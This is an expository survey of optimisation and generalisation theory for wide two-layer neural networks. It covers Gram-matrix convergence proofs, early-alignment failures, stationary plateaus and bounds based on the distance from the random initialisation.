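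The $n\times n$ matrix $H$ is the Gram matrix. Its entry $H_{ij}$ is the rate at which a small gradient step on example $j$ alone changes the output on example $i$, per unit of error on $j$. A matrix of inner products has no negative eigenvalues, and the quadratic form above is at least the smallest eigenvalue times $\|u-y\|^2=2L$. Therefore

$$\|\nabla L\|^2\ge 2\lambda_{\min}(H)\,L ,$$

and any $\varepsilon$-stationary point has a loss of at most $\varepsilon^2/(2\lambda_{\min}(H))$. For the average loss, the cap is $n$ times larger.

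The bad points of the previous section all have a tiny or singular Gram matrix. If every hidden unit is off for every image, all the gradients $\nabla u_i$ are zero and so is $H$. For the loss $\tfrac12(vu-1)^2$, $H$ is $u^2+v^2$. At $u=v=0.001$, $H$ is $0.000002$, so a gradient norm of 0.01 only guarantees that the loss is at most 25. In general, if the gradient is zero and the loss is not, then $(u-y)^\top H(u-y)=0$, so $H$ has a zero eigenvalue.

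Width matters because $H$ consists of inner products between $n$ vectors that have one entry per trained weight. With fewer than $n$ trained weights, these vectors are linearly dependent and $\lambda_{\min}(H)=0$. If only the hidden layer is trained, a useful bound therefore requires $hd\ge n$. Having enough weights doesn't guarantee that $\lambda_{\min}(H)$ is positive at the points that training visits, and ensuring this is the hard part.

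### Two inputs 60 degrees apart

Du, Zhai and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, studied the network

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt h}\sum_{r=1}^h a_r\,[w_r\cdot x]_+ ,$$

where $w_r$ holds the incoming weights of unit $r$ and the output signs $a_r=\pm1$ stay fixed. The gradient of $u_i$ with respect to $w_r$ is $a_rx_i/\sqrt h$ if the unit is on for $x_i$ and zero if it is off. So $H_{ij}$ is $x_i\cdot x_j$ times the share of units that are on for both inputs.

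With Gaussian starting weights and infinite width, that share becomes a probability. If the angle between the inputs is $\theta$, a random unit is on for both with probability $(\pi-\theta)/2\pi$. For inputs of length 1, the limiting matrix $H^\infty$ therefore has entries $\cos\theta\,(\pi-\theta)/2\pi$. Two inputs 60 degrees apart give

$$H^\infty=\begin{pmatrix}1/2&1/6\\1/6&1/2\end{pmatrix},$$

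with eigenvalues $2/3$ and $1/3$. A gradient norm of 0.01 then caps the loss at $0.0001/(2/3)=0.00015$. The cap gets weaker as the inputs come together:

| Angle between the inputs | Smallest eigenvalue of $H^\infty$ | Largest loss at gradient norm 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.5 | 0.0001 |
| 60° | 0.333 | 0.00015 |
| 10° | 0.035 | 0.0014 |
| 1° | 0.0029 | 0.018 |
| 0° | 0 | no cap |

In the last row, one image appears twice. If its two targets are $1$ and $-1$, the best output is 0, where the gradient is zero and the loss is 1.

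The matrix also determines the speed of training, since the outputs follow $du/dt=H(y-u)$ under gradient flow. In the 60-degree example, raising one output also raises the other, so errors of equal sign on the two inputs shrink like $e^{-2t/3}$ and errors of opposite sign like $e^{-t/3}$. Some labels therefore take longer to fit than others. Starting from errors of $1$ and $-1$, which is the slow case, the gradient norm falls to 0.01 by time 13. The general guarantee for smooth losses bounds this time by $L(0)/\varepsilon^2=10{,}000$.

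### The convergence theorem

Du and colleagues proved that a finite but very wide network behaves like this limit for the whole of training. Their theorem assumes the squared loss, inputs of length 1, bounded targets and no two parallel inputs. The hidden weights start as independent standard Gaussians and the output signs are random. Let $\lambda_0$ be the smallest eigenvalue of $H^\infty$ and $\delta$ a small allowed chance of failure. If the width is at least of order $n^6/(\lambda_0^4\delta^3)$ and the step size $\eta$ at most of order $\lambda_0/n^2$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the random start, every step $k$ satisfies

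$$\|u(k)-y\|^2\le\Big(1-\frac{\eta\lambda_0}{2}\Big)^k\|u(0)-y\|^2 .$$

Reaching a loss of $\varepsilon$ thus takes on the order of $(n^2/\lambda_0^2)\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ steps. The theorem's only condition on the labels concerns their size, so it also covers random labels, which is consistent with the memorisation that Zhang, Bengio and colleagues observed.

The required width does not depend on the target accuracy. Du and colleagues contrast this with an earlier theorem by Li and Liang for the cross-entropy loss, where the width has to grow as the accuracy improves. They also cite a 2016 result by Soudry and Carmon that, once $hd\ge n$, the training error is zero at every differentiable local minimum. But the ReLU loss has kinks, so gradient descent might not end at a differentiable point.

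The condition that no two inputs are parallel makes $\lambda_0$ positive. As a function of the weights $w$, the gradient feature of input $x_i$ equals $x_i$ on one side of the hyperplane $w\cdot x_i=0$ and zero on the other. Under the condition, each hyperplane contains a point that lies on none of the others. Near such a point on the hyperplane of $x_i$, only the feature of $x_i$ jumps, so no combination of the other features can cancel the jump. The features are therefore linearly independent, and $H^\infty$ has no zero eigenvalue.

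### Why the matrix stays well conditioned

The proof has to deal with a circular dependence. The loss falls quickly as long as the smallest eigenvalue of $H$ stays away from zero, the eigenvalue stays away from zero as long as the units' weights stay near their initial values, and the weights stay near their initial values as long as the loss falls quickly.

At initialisation, each entry of $H(0)$ is an average over $h$ independent units, so it lies within order $\sqrt{\ln(n/\delta)/h}$ of its limit. A width of order $(n^2/\lambda_0^2)\ln(n/\delta)$ makes $H(0)$ close enough to $H^\infty$ that the smallest eigenvalue of $H(0)$ is at least $\tfrac34\lambda_0$.

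With the output signs fixed, $H$ changes only when a unit switches on or off for some input. A unit that moves by less than $R$ can switch on or off for $x_i$ only if $|w_r(0)\cdot x_i|<R$. Since $w_r(0)\cdot x_i$ is a standard Gaussian, this happens with probability at most about $0.8R$. Summed over the $n^2$ entries, the change in $H$ is at most of order $n^2R/\delta$ with probability $1-\delta$. If $R$ is a small enough multiple of $\delta\lambda_0/n^2$, the smallest eigenvalue of $H$ stays above $\tfrac12\lambda_0$.

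**Movement.** Because of the factor $1/\sqrt h$ in the network, the gradient for one unit has norm at most $\sqrt{n/h}\,\|u-y\|$. While the loss decays geometrically, these gradients add up to a finite distance:

$$\|w_r(k)-w_r(0)\|\le\frac{4\sqrt n\,\|u(0)-y\|}{\sqrt h\,\lambda_0} .$$

The starting error $\|u(0)-y\|$ is of order $\sqrt n$, so each unit moves at most order $n/(\sqrt h\,\lambda_0)$.

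The argument works if each unit moves less than $R$, that is, if $n/(\sqrt h\lambda_0)$ is below a small multiple of $\delta\lambda_0/n^2$. This requires $h$ to be at least of order $n^6/\lambda_0^4$, times a power of $1/\delta$. For gradient flow, Du and colleagues finish the proof by contradiction. If a unit reached distance $R$, the matrix would have been well conditioned until the first time this happened, so the unit would have moved less than $R$ by then.

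For actual gradient descent steps they use induction and treat the units that might flip as an error term. One step then gives

$$\|u(k+1)-y\|^2\le\Big(1-\eta\lambda_0+\frac{C\eta n^2R}{\delta}+\eta^2n^2\Big)\|u(k)-y\|^2$$

for a constant $C$. The choice of $R$ keeps the third term small, and a step size of order $\lambda_0/n^2$ keeps the last one small, so the bracket is at most $1-\eta\lambda_0/2$. The kinks that ruin the guarantees for general non-smooth losses do little harm here because only a few units are near enough to a kink to cross it.

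In the 60-degree example with a million hidden units and starting errors of size 1, the movement bound is $8\times3/1{,}000=0.024$. About 1.9% of the units start close enough to a kink to flip on a given input. On average, these flips change $H$ by at most about 0.04, well below the smallest eigenvalue of 0.33, so the argument holds.

Du and colleagues extended the result to training both layers together, but only for gradient flow and with an extra logarithmic factor in the required width. Training the output weights adds a second Gram matrix, which has no negative eigenvalues and so cannot slow the decay of the training error.

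They also ran a small experiment with 1,000 random points on the unit sphere in 1,000 dimensions and random Gaussian targets. Over 100 epochs, wider networks converged faster, fewer of their units flipped, and the largest movement of any unit was smaller. The inputs were favourable, since random points in 1,000 dimensions are nearly at right angles and $\lambda_0$ is about a quarter. With $n=1{,}000$, the $n^6$ factor in the theorem's width requirement is $10^{18}$, so the experiment supports the mechanism at widths far below those the theorem covers.

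### How later work lowered the width

Du and colleagues bounded $H$ entry by entry with the simplest probability inequalities, and expected that sharper tools would reduce the required width. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2019), in *Towards moderate overparameterization*, reduced it with random matrix theory. They need a width $h$ of order $n^2/d$ for activations with bounded first and second derivatives, such as softplus, and of order $n^4/d^3$ for ReLU. Gradient descent then takes about $(n/d)\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ steps.

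The widths above require a stronger condition on the data. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi form a matrix whose $i$-th row lists all products of two coordinates of $x_i$, and the width they require depends on its smallest singular value. For random points on the sphere with $n$ between $d$ and a small multiple of $d^2$, that value is roughly constant and the widths above apply. There is still a gap between these widths and practice, because in their experiments gradient descent fitted the data once the number of weights exceeded $n$ by a constant factor.

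Larger savings came from giving up the squared loss. With labels $y_i=\pm1$ and the logistic loss $\frac1n\sum_i\ln(1+e^{-y_iu_i})$, the gradient is

$$\nabla L=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n q_i\,y_i\nabla u_i,\qquad q_i=\frac1{1+e^{y_iu_i}},$$

where $q_i$ is the probability the loss attaches to the wrong label. Suppose there is a unit-length direction $D$ in weight space with $y_i\langle\nabla u_i,D\rangle\ge\gamma>0$ for every example, so that one small move improves all the answers at once. The gradient is at least as long as its component along $D$, hence

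$$\|\nabla L\|\ge\frac{\gamma}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n q_i .$$

A misclassified example has $q_i\ge\tfrac12$. So at an $\varepsilon$-stationary point the fraction of training errors is at most $2\varepsilon/\gamma$, and $\lambda_{\min}(H)$ does not appear.

Two inputs one degree apart illustrate the difference. Their smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\min}$ is only 0.0029. If they have the same label, the best $\gamma$ is still about 0.71, since any step that reduces the error on one also reduces it on the other. If their labels differ, $\gamma$ is about 0.04. A positive $\lambda_{\min}$ always gives a positive $\gamma$, because $\gamma\ge\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}/n}$, but $\gamma$ can be positive even when $\lambda_{\min}$ is zero.

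*Gradient Descent can Learn Less Over-parameterized Two-layer Neural Networks on Classification Problems* (Nitanda, Chinot and Suzuki, 2019) assumes a separability condition of this kind, which limits how far each unit may move rather than their total movement. For smooth activations, a width of order $\varepsilon^{-3/2}$, up to logarithms, is enough to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ on new data, with about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ training examples and $\varepsilon^{-1}$ steps. For $n$ training examples, this width is about $n^{3/4}$, which is less than one hidden unit per example.

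Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, lowered the width required for ReLU networks to one polylogarithmic in $n$, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$, with the same number of examples and steps. The width still depends polynomially on $1/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the margin. With random labels the margin can be as small as order $1/\sqrt n$, which makes the required width polynomial in $n$ again. The requirement can therefore differ between real and random labels, unlike the one in the theorem of Du and colleagues.

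Chen, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *How Much Over-parameterization Is Sufficient to Learn Deep ReLU Networks?*, extended the polylogarithmic width result to networks of any depth. They assume that some weight setting within a small distance of the random start has a loss below $\varepsilon$ on every example, and then show that gradient descent reaches a training loss of $3\varepsilon$ in order $1/\varepsilon$ steps. They defend this assumption by noting that trained networks commonly classify all their training data correctly. This shows that good weights exist, but not that they lie so close to the start. The assumption is better supported under the separability conditions, which imply it.

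The table compares these requirements for $n=10{,}000$ and $d=1{,}000$, with constants, margins and $\lambda_0$ ignored and $\varepsilon=0.01$.

| Result | Loss and activation | Width | At these sizes | Condition on the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | squared, ReLU | $n^6/\lambda_0^4$ | $10^{24}$ | no two inputs parallel |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | squared, ReLU | $n^4/d^3$ | $10^7$ | well-spread inputs |
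| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | squared, smooth | $n^2/d$ | $10^5$ | well-spread inputs |
| Nitanda and colleagues | logistic, smooth | $\varepsilon^{-3/2}$ | $10^3$ | separable labels |
| Ji and Telgarsky | logistic, ReLU | power of $\ln(n/\varepsilon)$ | power of about 14 | separable labels |
| Chen and colleagues | logistic, ReLU, any depth | power of $\ln(n/\varepsilon)$ | power of about 14 | good weights near the start |

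The fall from $10^{24}$ to a power of 14 comes partly from better mathematics and partly from an easier task. The squared-loss theorems guarantee an exact fit to arbitrary targets at a geometric rate, while the logistic theorems guarantee correct classification of separable labels in about $1/\varepsilon$ steps.

### Quadratic units

A small gradient can imply a small loss even when the weights move far from their starting values. In *Stationary Points of Shallow Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation Function*, Gamarnik, Kızıldağ and Zadik (2019) studied networks that compute $f(x)=\|Wx\|^2$, with labels from a "teacher" network of the same form with weights $W^*$. Let $e_i$ be the error on example $i$ and $M=\frac1n\sum_ie_ix_ix_i^\top$. The average squared error is the inner product of $M$ with $W^\top W-W^{*\top}W^*$, and its gradient is $4WM$. If $W$ has full rank, a zero gradient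 implies $M=0$ and therefore zero loss.

Full rank therefore serves the same purpose here as a positive $\lambda_{\min}(H)$ does for ReLU networks. Gamarnik and colleagues showed that if $W^*$ has full rank, the loss at any rank-deficient $W$ is bounded away from zero. Gradient descent that starts below this barrier cannot cross it and gets close to the teacher's solution in polynomial time. If the teacher's weights are random and the width exceeds a multiple of $d^2$, a suitable multiple of the identity matrix gives a starting point below the barrier. The result depends heavily on the teacher, since arbitrary labels need not have an exact solution of this form.

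### Three points that a wide network fails to fit

*Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) gives a data set of three points on which training fails for ReLU networks of every width. Each input is a position on a line, plus a second coordinate near 1 that acts as a bias. One example that meets the paper's conditions has positions $-0.9$, $0$ and $0.9$ with targets $1$, $0.1$ and $1$. A network with two hidden units can fit these points exactly, for instance $[0.1-x]_++[\tfrac{10}{9}x]_+$.

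Both layers train under gradient flow on the squared loss. Every unit starts with an output weight of order $\kappa/\sqrt h$ and incoming weights no larger than that. Boursier and Flammarion proved that for $\kappa$ below some threshold, training converges to the least-squares straight line. In the example, that line is the constant 0.7, which misses the targets by 0.3, 0.6 and 0.3. The threshold depends on the data but not on the width, so training still fails as $h\to\infty$.

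While the weights are tiny, the output is nearly zero and every unit with a positive output weight is pulled towards the same vector, the average of the inputs weighted by their targets. In this phase the units turn but barely grow. The three input vectors make acute angles with each other, so the units line up in one direction, in which they are active on all three points, except for units that start inactive on all three, which never move. The aligned units then grow together and act as a single unit, which can only produce a straight line across the three points.

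Once the network has reached the line, it cannot improve the fit. The errors $u-y$ are then $-0.3$, $0.6$ and $-0.3$, so adding a small unit with outputs $s_1,s_2,s_3$ and output weight $a$ changes the loss in proportion to $0.6a\,(s_2-\tfrac12(s_1+s_3))$. The bracket is never positive because a ReLU unit's output is a convex function of position, so a unit with a negative output weight cannot lower the loss. A unit with a positive output weight that is active at only one end would lower it, but no such unit remains after the alignment.

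The Gram matrix $H$ must be singular at this point. When every unit is on for all the inputs or for none, $H_{ij}=x_i^\top Ax_j$ for a fixed $2\times2$ matrix $A$, so the $3\times3$ matrix $H$ for three examples has rank at most 2.

In Boursier and Flammarion's experiment on three points that break the theorem's exact conditions, gradient descent still settled on the line after two million steps. Another of their runs ended with a network equivalent to one with 5 units on data that needed 8. However, training succeeds in the three-point example if the incoming weights are allowed to start larger than the output weights, because output weights can then change sign and restore the missing directions. Boursier and Flammarion expect similar failures on many low-dimensional data sets, but they have proved this only for small examples of this type.

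### Plateaus that widening leaves in place

Widening a network does not remove the bad stationary points of the narrower one. We can replace a hidden unit with several copies that have the same incoming weights, and divide its output weight among them in shares $p_j$ that sum to 1. This leaves the function unchanged, and a stationary point remains stationary for every choice of shares, so the wider network has a plateau of stationary points with the same loss. *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Ding, Li and Sun, 2026) determines which points on this plateau are local minima when the activation is smooth and the loss is squared error.

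The answer depends on a curvature matrix for the copied unit,

$$B=v\sum_{k=1}^n(u_k-y_k)\,\sigma''(w\cdot x_k)\,x_kx_k^\top ,$$

where $v$ is its output weight, $w$ its incoming weights and $\sigma''$ the second derivative of the activation. Move copy $j$ by $z_j$ in such a way that $\sum_jp_jz_j=0$. The first-order changes in the output cancel, and the loss changes by about $\tfrac12\sum_jp_j\,z_j^\top Bz_j$.

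Suppose the narrow network is at a local minimum with nonzero loss, $B$ is positive definite and $v=2$. Splitting $v$ into 1.5 and 0.5 gives shares of 0.75 and 0.25, and moving the copies by $z$ and $-3z$ makes the sum $3z^\top Bz$, which is positive. Splitting $v$ into 3 and $-1$ gives shares of 1.5 and $-0.5$, and moving the copies by $z$ and $3z$ makes the sum $-3z^\top Bz$, so the loss falls. Ding and colleagues proved that when $B$ is positive definite, the wide network has a local minimum if all the shares are positive and a saddle otherwise. If $B$ has eigenvalues of both signs, every point on the plateau is a saddle. Splitting a saddle of the narrow network also gives only saddles.

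Widening thus creates paths around most bad minima but does not remove them all. This is compatible with the convergence theorems because they only describe the path from a particular random start, and $H$ never becomes singular on that path.

### A plateau that training leaves again

Sometimes the early alignment only delays training. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, trained two ReLU units to imitate two others whose weights are unit vectors at most 90 degrees apart. The loss is an average over all Gaussian inputs, not over a finite training set. They proved that every stationary point at which both trained units are nonzero is either a perfect fit or a saddle.

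When the initial weights are small, both units first turn towards the direction halfway between the two targets and grow there, approaching a saddle in finite time. For targets at right angles, the loss at this saddle is about 0.089, or 13% of its value when the output is zero. Yet from almost every initialisation, gradient flow eventually separates the units and reaches a perfect fit. In simulations, the time to separate grew with the logarithm of the input dimension, while the time from separation to the perfect fit hardly depended on the dimension.

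The aligned units can separate in this case because infinitely many Gaussian inputs always include some near the units' shared kink, where moving the units apart changes the output. None of Boursier and Flammarion's three points is near the kink, so a small rotation of the aligned units can only produce another straight line.

### Why the scale of the start decides

Both the convergence theorem and the three-point failure hold for arbitrarily wide ReLU networks trained on the squared loss, but they assume initial weights of very different sizes. In the network of Du and colleagues, the absolute value of a unit's initial output weight times the length of its incoming weight vector is about $\sqrt{d/h}$. Summed over all units, these products come to about $\sqrt{dh}$, which grows with the width $h$. In the network of Boursier and Flammarion, the sum is at most of order $\kappa^2$ at any width.

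With the large initialisation, many small contributions nearly cancel, and tiny changes to each unit are enough to fit the targets. The units therefore keep their random directions, and $H$ stays close to $H^\infty$. With the small initialisation, $H$ is only of order $\kappa^2$. The units must grow many times larger before the output is large enough to matter, and before then they all turn towards a few directions. By the time the network starts to fit the data, it has lost the variety of directions that made $\lambda_{\min}(H)$ positive.

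Earlier theorems by Chizat and Bach and by Wojtowytsch show that infinitely wide networks can reach a global minimum at the smaller scale too. According to Boursier and Flammarion, those theorems need either a differentiable activation or infinitely many data points to keep the neurons' directions varied, and their own example has neither.

Large initial weights can also make a network do worse on new data. They lead to lazy training, in which the weights hardly move and the network behaves like a linear model in fixed random features, so its hidden units learn nothing. Boursier and Flammarion suggest an intermediate initialisation scale as the best compromise in practice, but note that such scales are harder to analyse than either extreme.

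## How far do the weights move from their random start?

In deep networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the distance from initialisation (the norm of the difference between the trained weights and their random starting values) mostly stays the same or shrinks as the network widens. For very wide two-layer networks, a similar result follows from the convergence theorem of Du and colleagues. If each of $h$ hidden units moves at most order $n/(\sqrt h\,\lambda_0)$, the hidden layer moves at most $\sqrt h$ times as far, which is order $n/\lambda_0$ at any width. In the example with two inputs 60 degrees apart, this bound is 24 for both a million and a hundred million units, while the norm of the starting weights grows from about 1,400 to 14,000.

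Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Generalization in Deep Networks*, asked whether staying near the random start could explain why wide networks generalise. If training always ends near the start, a bound would only need to cover the functions there, and that class might be small enough to make the bound useful. They first published the work in 2017, two years before their case against uniform convergence.

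### Distance from zero and distance from the start

Nagarajan and Kolter used Xavier initialisation, which draws each weight from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of order $1/\sqrt h$ at width $h$. A weight matrix between two hidden layers has $h^2$ entries, so its initial Frobenius norm is about $\sqrt h$, or 32 at width 1,024 and 64 at width 4,096. The distance between two independent random starts is about $\sqrt2$ times that norm. A ball around zero that contains the trained network must therefore grow with the width, while the radius of a ball around the start only has to match the distance the weights move during training.

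A two-layer network has no matrix between two hidden layers. If its weights are initialised with variance $1/h$, its $h\times d$ hidden matrix has an initial norm of about $\sqrt d$, which is 28 on MNIST at every width. The initial norm grows with width only if the weights start larger. With variance $2/d$, another common choice, it is about $\sqrt{2h}$. The benefit of measuring from the initial weights rather than from zero therefore depends on the depth and the initialisation scheme.

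### Effective capacity

Nagarajan and Kolter define the effective capacity for a fixed data distribution, fixed starting weights $\theta_0$ and a fixed training algorithm $A$. It is a set $\mathcal H$ of weight settings that training almost always ends in:

$$\Pr_S\big[A(S,\theta_0)\in\mathcal H\big]\ge 1-\delta ,$$

where $S$ is a random draw of $n$ training examples and $A$ trains to zero loss. If $A$ is itself random, as SGD is, its randomness can either count towards the probability or stay fixed along with $\theta_0$.

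The experimenter draws the initial weights $\theta_0$ before seeing any data, so a uniform convergence bound may use a class $\mathcal H$ that depends on them. If the bound holds for all of $\mathcal H$ with probability $1-\delta$, it applies to the trained network with probability at least $1-2\delta$. Many sets satisfy the definition, including the set of all weight settings, and the aim is to find a small one that is simple enough to analyse. The simplest candidate is a ball of some radius $\Delta$ around $\theta_0$.

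Dziugaite and Roy had used this distance earlier in 2017 in a PAC-Bayesian bound, which applies to a probability distribution over networks instead of a single network. Such a bound grows with the KL divergence between the distribution after training and one chosen beforehand. If both are Gaussians with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, centred on the trained weights and the random start respectively, the divergence is $\Delta^2/2\sigma^2$. Dziugaite and Roy used SGD to keep their bound small explicitly. Nagarajan and Kolter reported that SGD limits the distance without an explicit constraint.

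### The measurements

Their networks had four hidden layers of equal width, so they were not two-layer networks. They trained the networks using SGD with batches of 64. On MNIST with the cross-entropy loss, they stopped once at least 99% of the training images had a margin of 10 or more. With the squared loss, they stopped when the loss reached 0.001 for most MNIST runs and 0.02 for CIFAR-10.

The weights' distance from their random start stayed flat or fell as width increased, in both data sets and for both losses. In some runs it rose slightly at very large widths, roughly with the logarithm of the width. The generalisation error also stayed constant or fell.

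Label noise increased the distance, and the increase was larger with more training data. This suggests that the distance grows with how much a network has to memorise. But the noisy-label runs stopped early, at a squared loss of 0.1 for labels of $\pm1$. A prediction with the wrong sign has a squared loss of at least 1, so the networks could still have been getting up to a tenth of the labels wrong.

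The distance also grew with the number of training examples, typically between $n^{0.25}$ and $n^{0.4}$ for clean labels. With ten times as much data, the weights therefore moved 1.8 to 2.5 times as far. A bound proportional to $\Delta/\sqrt n$ would then shrink by only 21% to 44%, compared with 68% if $\Delta$ were fixed.

### Linear networks and untrained networks

Nagarajan and Kolter could not prove a width-independent bound for ReLU networks within a fixed distance of the start. They proved one for networks with the same layers but no ReLU. With $\ell$ weight matrices, the Rademacher complexity is at most of order

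$$\frac{\ell\,C^\ell(\Delta+1)^\ell\,\max_i\|x_i\|}{\sqrt n},$$

where $C$ grows at most logarithmically. (The 2019 text leaves out the division by $n$ in the definition, and Nagarajan (2021), in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, his doctoral thesis, restores it.)

The proof uses the spectral norm of a matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. For a random $h\times h$ start, the spectral norm is about 2 at any large width, while the Frobenius norm is $\sqrt h$. Training adds at most $\Delta$ to the spectral norm. Without biases, the network computes $w\cdot x$ for a single vector $w$, whose length is at most the product of the $\ell$ spectral norms. Linear functions with weight vectors of length at most $B$ can match random signs with an average correlation of at most $B\max_i\|x_i\|/\sqrt n$, which gives the result. Nagarajan and Kolter instead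 remove one layer at a time, which lets them include the biases.

They saw the theorem as a first test, because if the class of linear networks had grown more complex with width, there would have been no hope for ReLU networks. But the theorem is little evidence about ReLU networks, because its proof moves the sum over random signs through each layer, which a ReLU does not allow. At the measured distances, the guarantee would also eventually get worse with more data, since with five weight matrices and $\Delta$ growing like $n^{0.25}$, the formula eventually grows like $n^{0.75}$.

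They also showed why a norm measured from zero can mislead. An untrained network is a function chosen independently of the data, so with 60,000 examples its training and test errors differ by less than 0.7 percentage points with 99% probability, at any width. Both errors are near 90% on ten balanced classes, so the network generalises only in the sense that this gap is small. Yet the product of the squared Frobenius norms of its $\ell$ weight matrices grows with the width $h$ like $h^{\ell-2}$, which for five matrices means eightfold with each doubling of the width. For a two-layer network the exponent is zero, so this argument does not apply.

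### Why the distance stays small

Nagarajan and Kolter left open why training keeps the distance small and whether a small distance is enough to explain generalisation. Nagarajan's 2021 thesis still listed both questions as open.

Lazy training answers the first question for very wide two-layer networks with the squared loss, because the outputs are then almost linear in the weights. Let $e=y-u(0)$ be the errors at the start. Many weight changes would correct them, and gradient flow finds the shortest, which has length

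$$\Delta=\sqrt{e^\top H^{-1}e}.$$

$\Delta$ depends on width only through the Gram matrix $H$, which approaches a limit as the network widens. For the two inputs 60 degrees apart, $\Delta$ is 1.7 if the errors are $(1,1)$ and 2.4 if they are $(1,-1)$, far below the general bound of 24. Errors that are slow to correct require more movement, which may explain why noisy labels push the weights further. Each extra training example adds a condition on the weight change, so the shortest change that meets every condition can only get longer as $n$ grows.

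Outside the lazy regime, the explanation of how far the weights move is less complete. *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (Lei and Xie, 2026) cites several proofs that gradient methods keep the distance from initialisation bounded in shallow and deep networks. Under cross-entropy, however, the weights must grow without limit for the loss to approach zero, so the distances in the MNIST cross-entropy runs depend on the rule that stopped training at a margin of 10.

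### When a small distance is enough

Keeping the weights close to their start does not limit the complexity of every model. Magen and Shamir (2023), in *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks*, studied functions $f(Wx)$, where $f$ is a fixed function of all the hidden values together, with slope at most 1, and $W$ is within distance 1 of its start $W^0$. For any number of points, they found an $f$ and a $W^0$ for which such functions can produce every possible labelling of the points. In their construction, $W^0x$ encodes the index of the input $x$, the change in $W$ adds a code for the whole list of labels, and $f$ uses the index to look up the label. The start can have a very small spectral norm, but it can't be zero. For $W^0=0$, the number of examples needed to learn is finite at any width, though exponential in the square of the distance.

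SGD can still learn in some of these cases. If $f$ is a convex loss, Magen and Shamir note that one pass of SGD comes within $\Delta/\sqrt n$ of the best loss in the ball on average, so 100 examples are enough for an excess loss of 0.1 at $\Delta=1$. They also built a convex example in which uniform convergence fails, so a small distance can be enough for learning even without uniform convergence.

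An ordinary hidden layer applies the same function to each unit separately, and this makes a large difference. Neyshabur and colleagues (2018) used the distance in a bound for two-layer ReLU networks, and Daniely and Granot (2022), in *On the Sample Complexity of Two-Layer Networks*, reduced the dependence on width to a logarithm. For one output, inputs of length at most 1 and an activation with slope at most 1, the number of examples that guarantees a gap of $\epsilon$ is, up to logarithms,

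$$\frac{\|v\|^2\big(\Delta^2+\|W^0\|_2^2\big)}{\epsilon^2},$$

where $v$ holds the output weights and $\|W^0\|_2$ is the spectral norm of the starting hidden weights.

Daniely and Granot's proof counts the bits needed to describe a trained network approximately, using a random description that is correct on average. The ReLU makes this difficult because applying it to an estimate that is correct on average can give a result that is not. They solve this with a chain of increasingly accurate estimates, in which those that need more bits are sent rarely and given more weight. The number of bits for each unit is proportional to the square of the distance it has moved, so even a million units that have barely moved add little. Their earlier *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks via Approximate Description Length* (2019) used the same technique for deeper networks but did not cover the ReLU.

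The hidden logarithmic factor greatly increases the number of examples needed. With $\|v\|=1$, $\Delta=10$ and $\|W^0\|_2=2$, the formula without this factor gives 10,400 examples for a gap of 0.1. The factor is the cube of a logarithm, which is about 1,300 for $n=60{,}000$, so including it brings the total to roughly 14 million examples.

Magen and Shamir removed the width from the bound, but only for smooth activations. Their bound depends on how fast the activation's slope changes. For the smoothed ReLU with $k=100$, that rate is 25, which multiplies the distance-dependent part of the bound by 26 and the number of examples needed by almost 700. They did not know whether smoothness was necessary.

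### A bound below 1 on two digits

Lei and Xie replace the overall distance with a path norm, which weights each unit's movement by the size of its output weights:

$$\kappa=\sum_{r=1}^h\sum_{k=1}^c|v_{kr}|\,\|w_r-w_r^0\| .$$

This is at most $\sqrt c\,\|V\|_F\,\|W-W^0\|_F$ and can be much smaller. For a single output with equal output weights, it is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt h$ if only one unit moves, and there is no saving if all units move equally far. Lei and Xie's bound holds for any activation with bounded slope and depends on the width only logarithmically, apart from a term for the starting network:

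$$\frac{\|V\|_F}{n}\Big(c\sum_{r=1}^h\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma(w_r^0\cdot x_i)^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

They report that this term does not grow with width under Kaiming initialisation, which scales the variance to suit ReLU units. This is true if the hidden weights have variance $2/h$. If the variance is $2/d$, as in the other version of the scheme, the term grows like $\sqrt h$ for output weights of fixed norm. They also prove a lower bound for ReLU networks that matches their upper bound up to a logarithmic factor, so the upper bound can't be improved much for the class of all networks within a given distance of the random start.

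In the main experiment, they trained two-layer ReLU networks to tell the digit 1 from the digit 7, using 13,007 MNIST images and widths from 64 to 262,144. The path norm measured from the random initial weights was much smaller than the one measured from zero and barely changed with width. Their bound, with all constants included, stayed below 1 at every width, even with about 20,000 weights per training image. They also tested a two-class CIFAR-10 task, and none of the earlier bounds they computed stayed below 1 in every setting.

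A bound below 1 is a weak guarantee here, since always answering "1" gets only 48% of these images wrong. Lei and Xie also trained only briefly, using a learning rate of 0.001 and stopping once the training error fell below 0.1 or after 20 epochs (at most about 1,020 steps). Longer training could move the weights further and raise the bound.

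## What does the bound of Neyshabur et al. (2018) prove?

Neyshabur et al. (2018) proved that, with high probability, every two-layer ReLU network has an error on new data of at most its margin error on the training set plus a complexity term. This term grows with how far the hidden units have moved from their random start and with the size of their outgoing weights. A further term grows like $\sqrt{h/n}$, where $h$ is the number of hidden units and $n$ is the number of training examples. The theorem covers every setting of the weights, so it doesn't show which weights gradient descent finds. With 60,000 training examples and the proof's constants, the bound exceeds 1 for any network with more than about 1,330 hidden units.

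### Unit capacity and unit impact

Hidden unit $j$ has incoming weights $u_j$, random starting weights $u_j^0$ and outgoing weights $v_j$. Neyshabur and colleagues define

$$\beta_j=\|u_j-u_j^0\|\ \ \text{(unit capacity)},\qquad \alpha_j=\|v_j\|\ \ \text{(unit impact)}.$$

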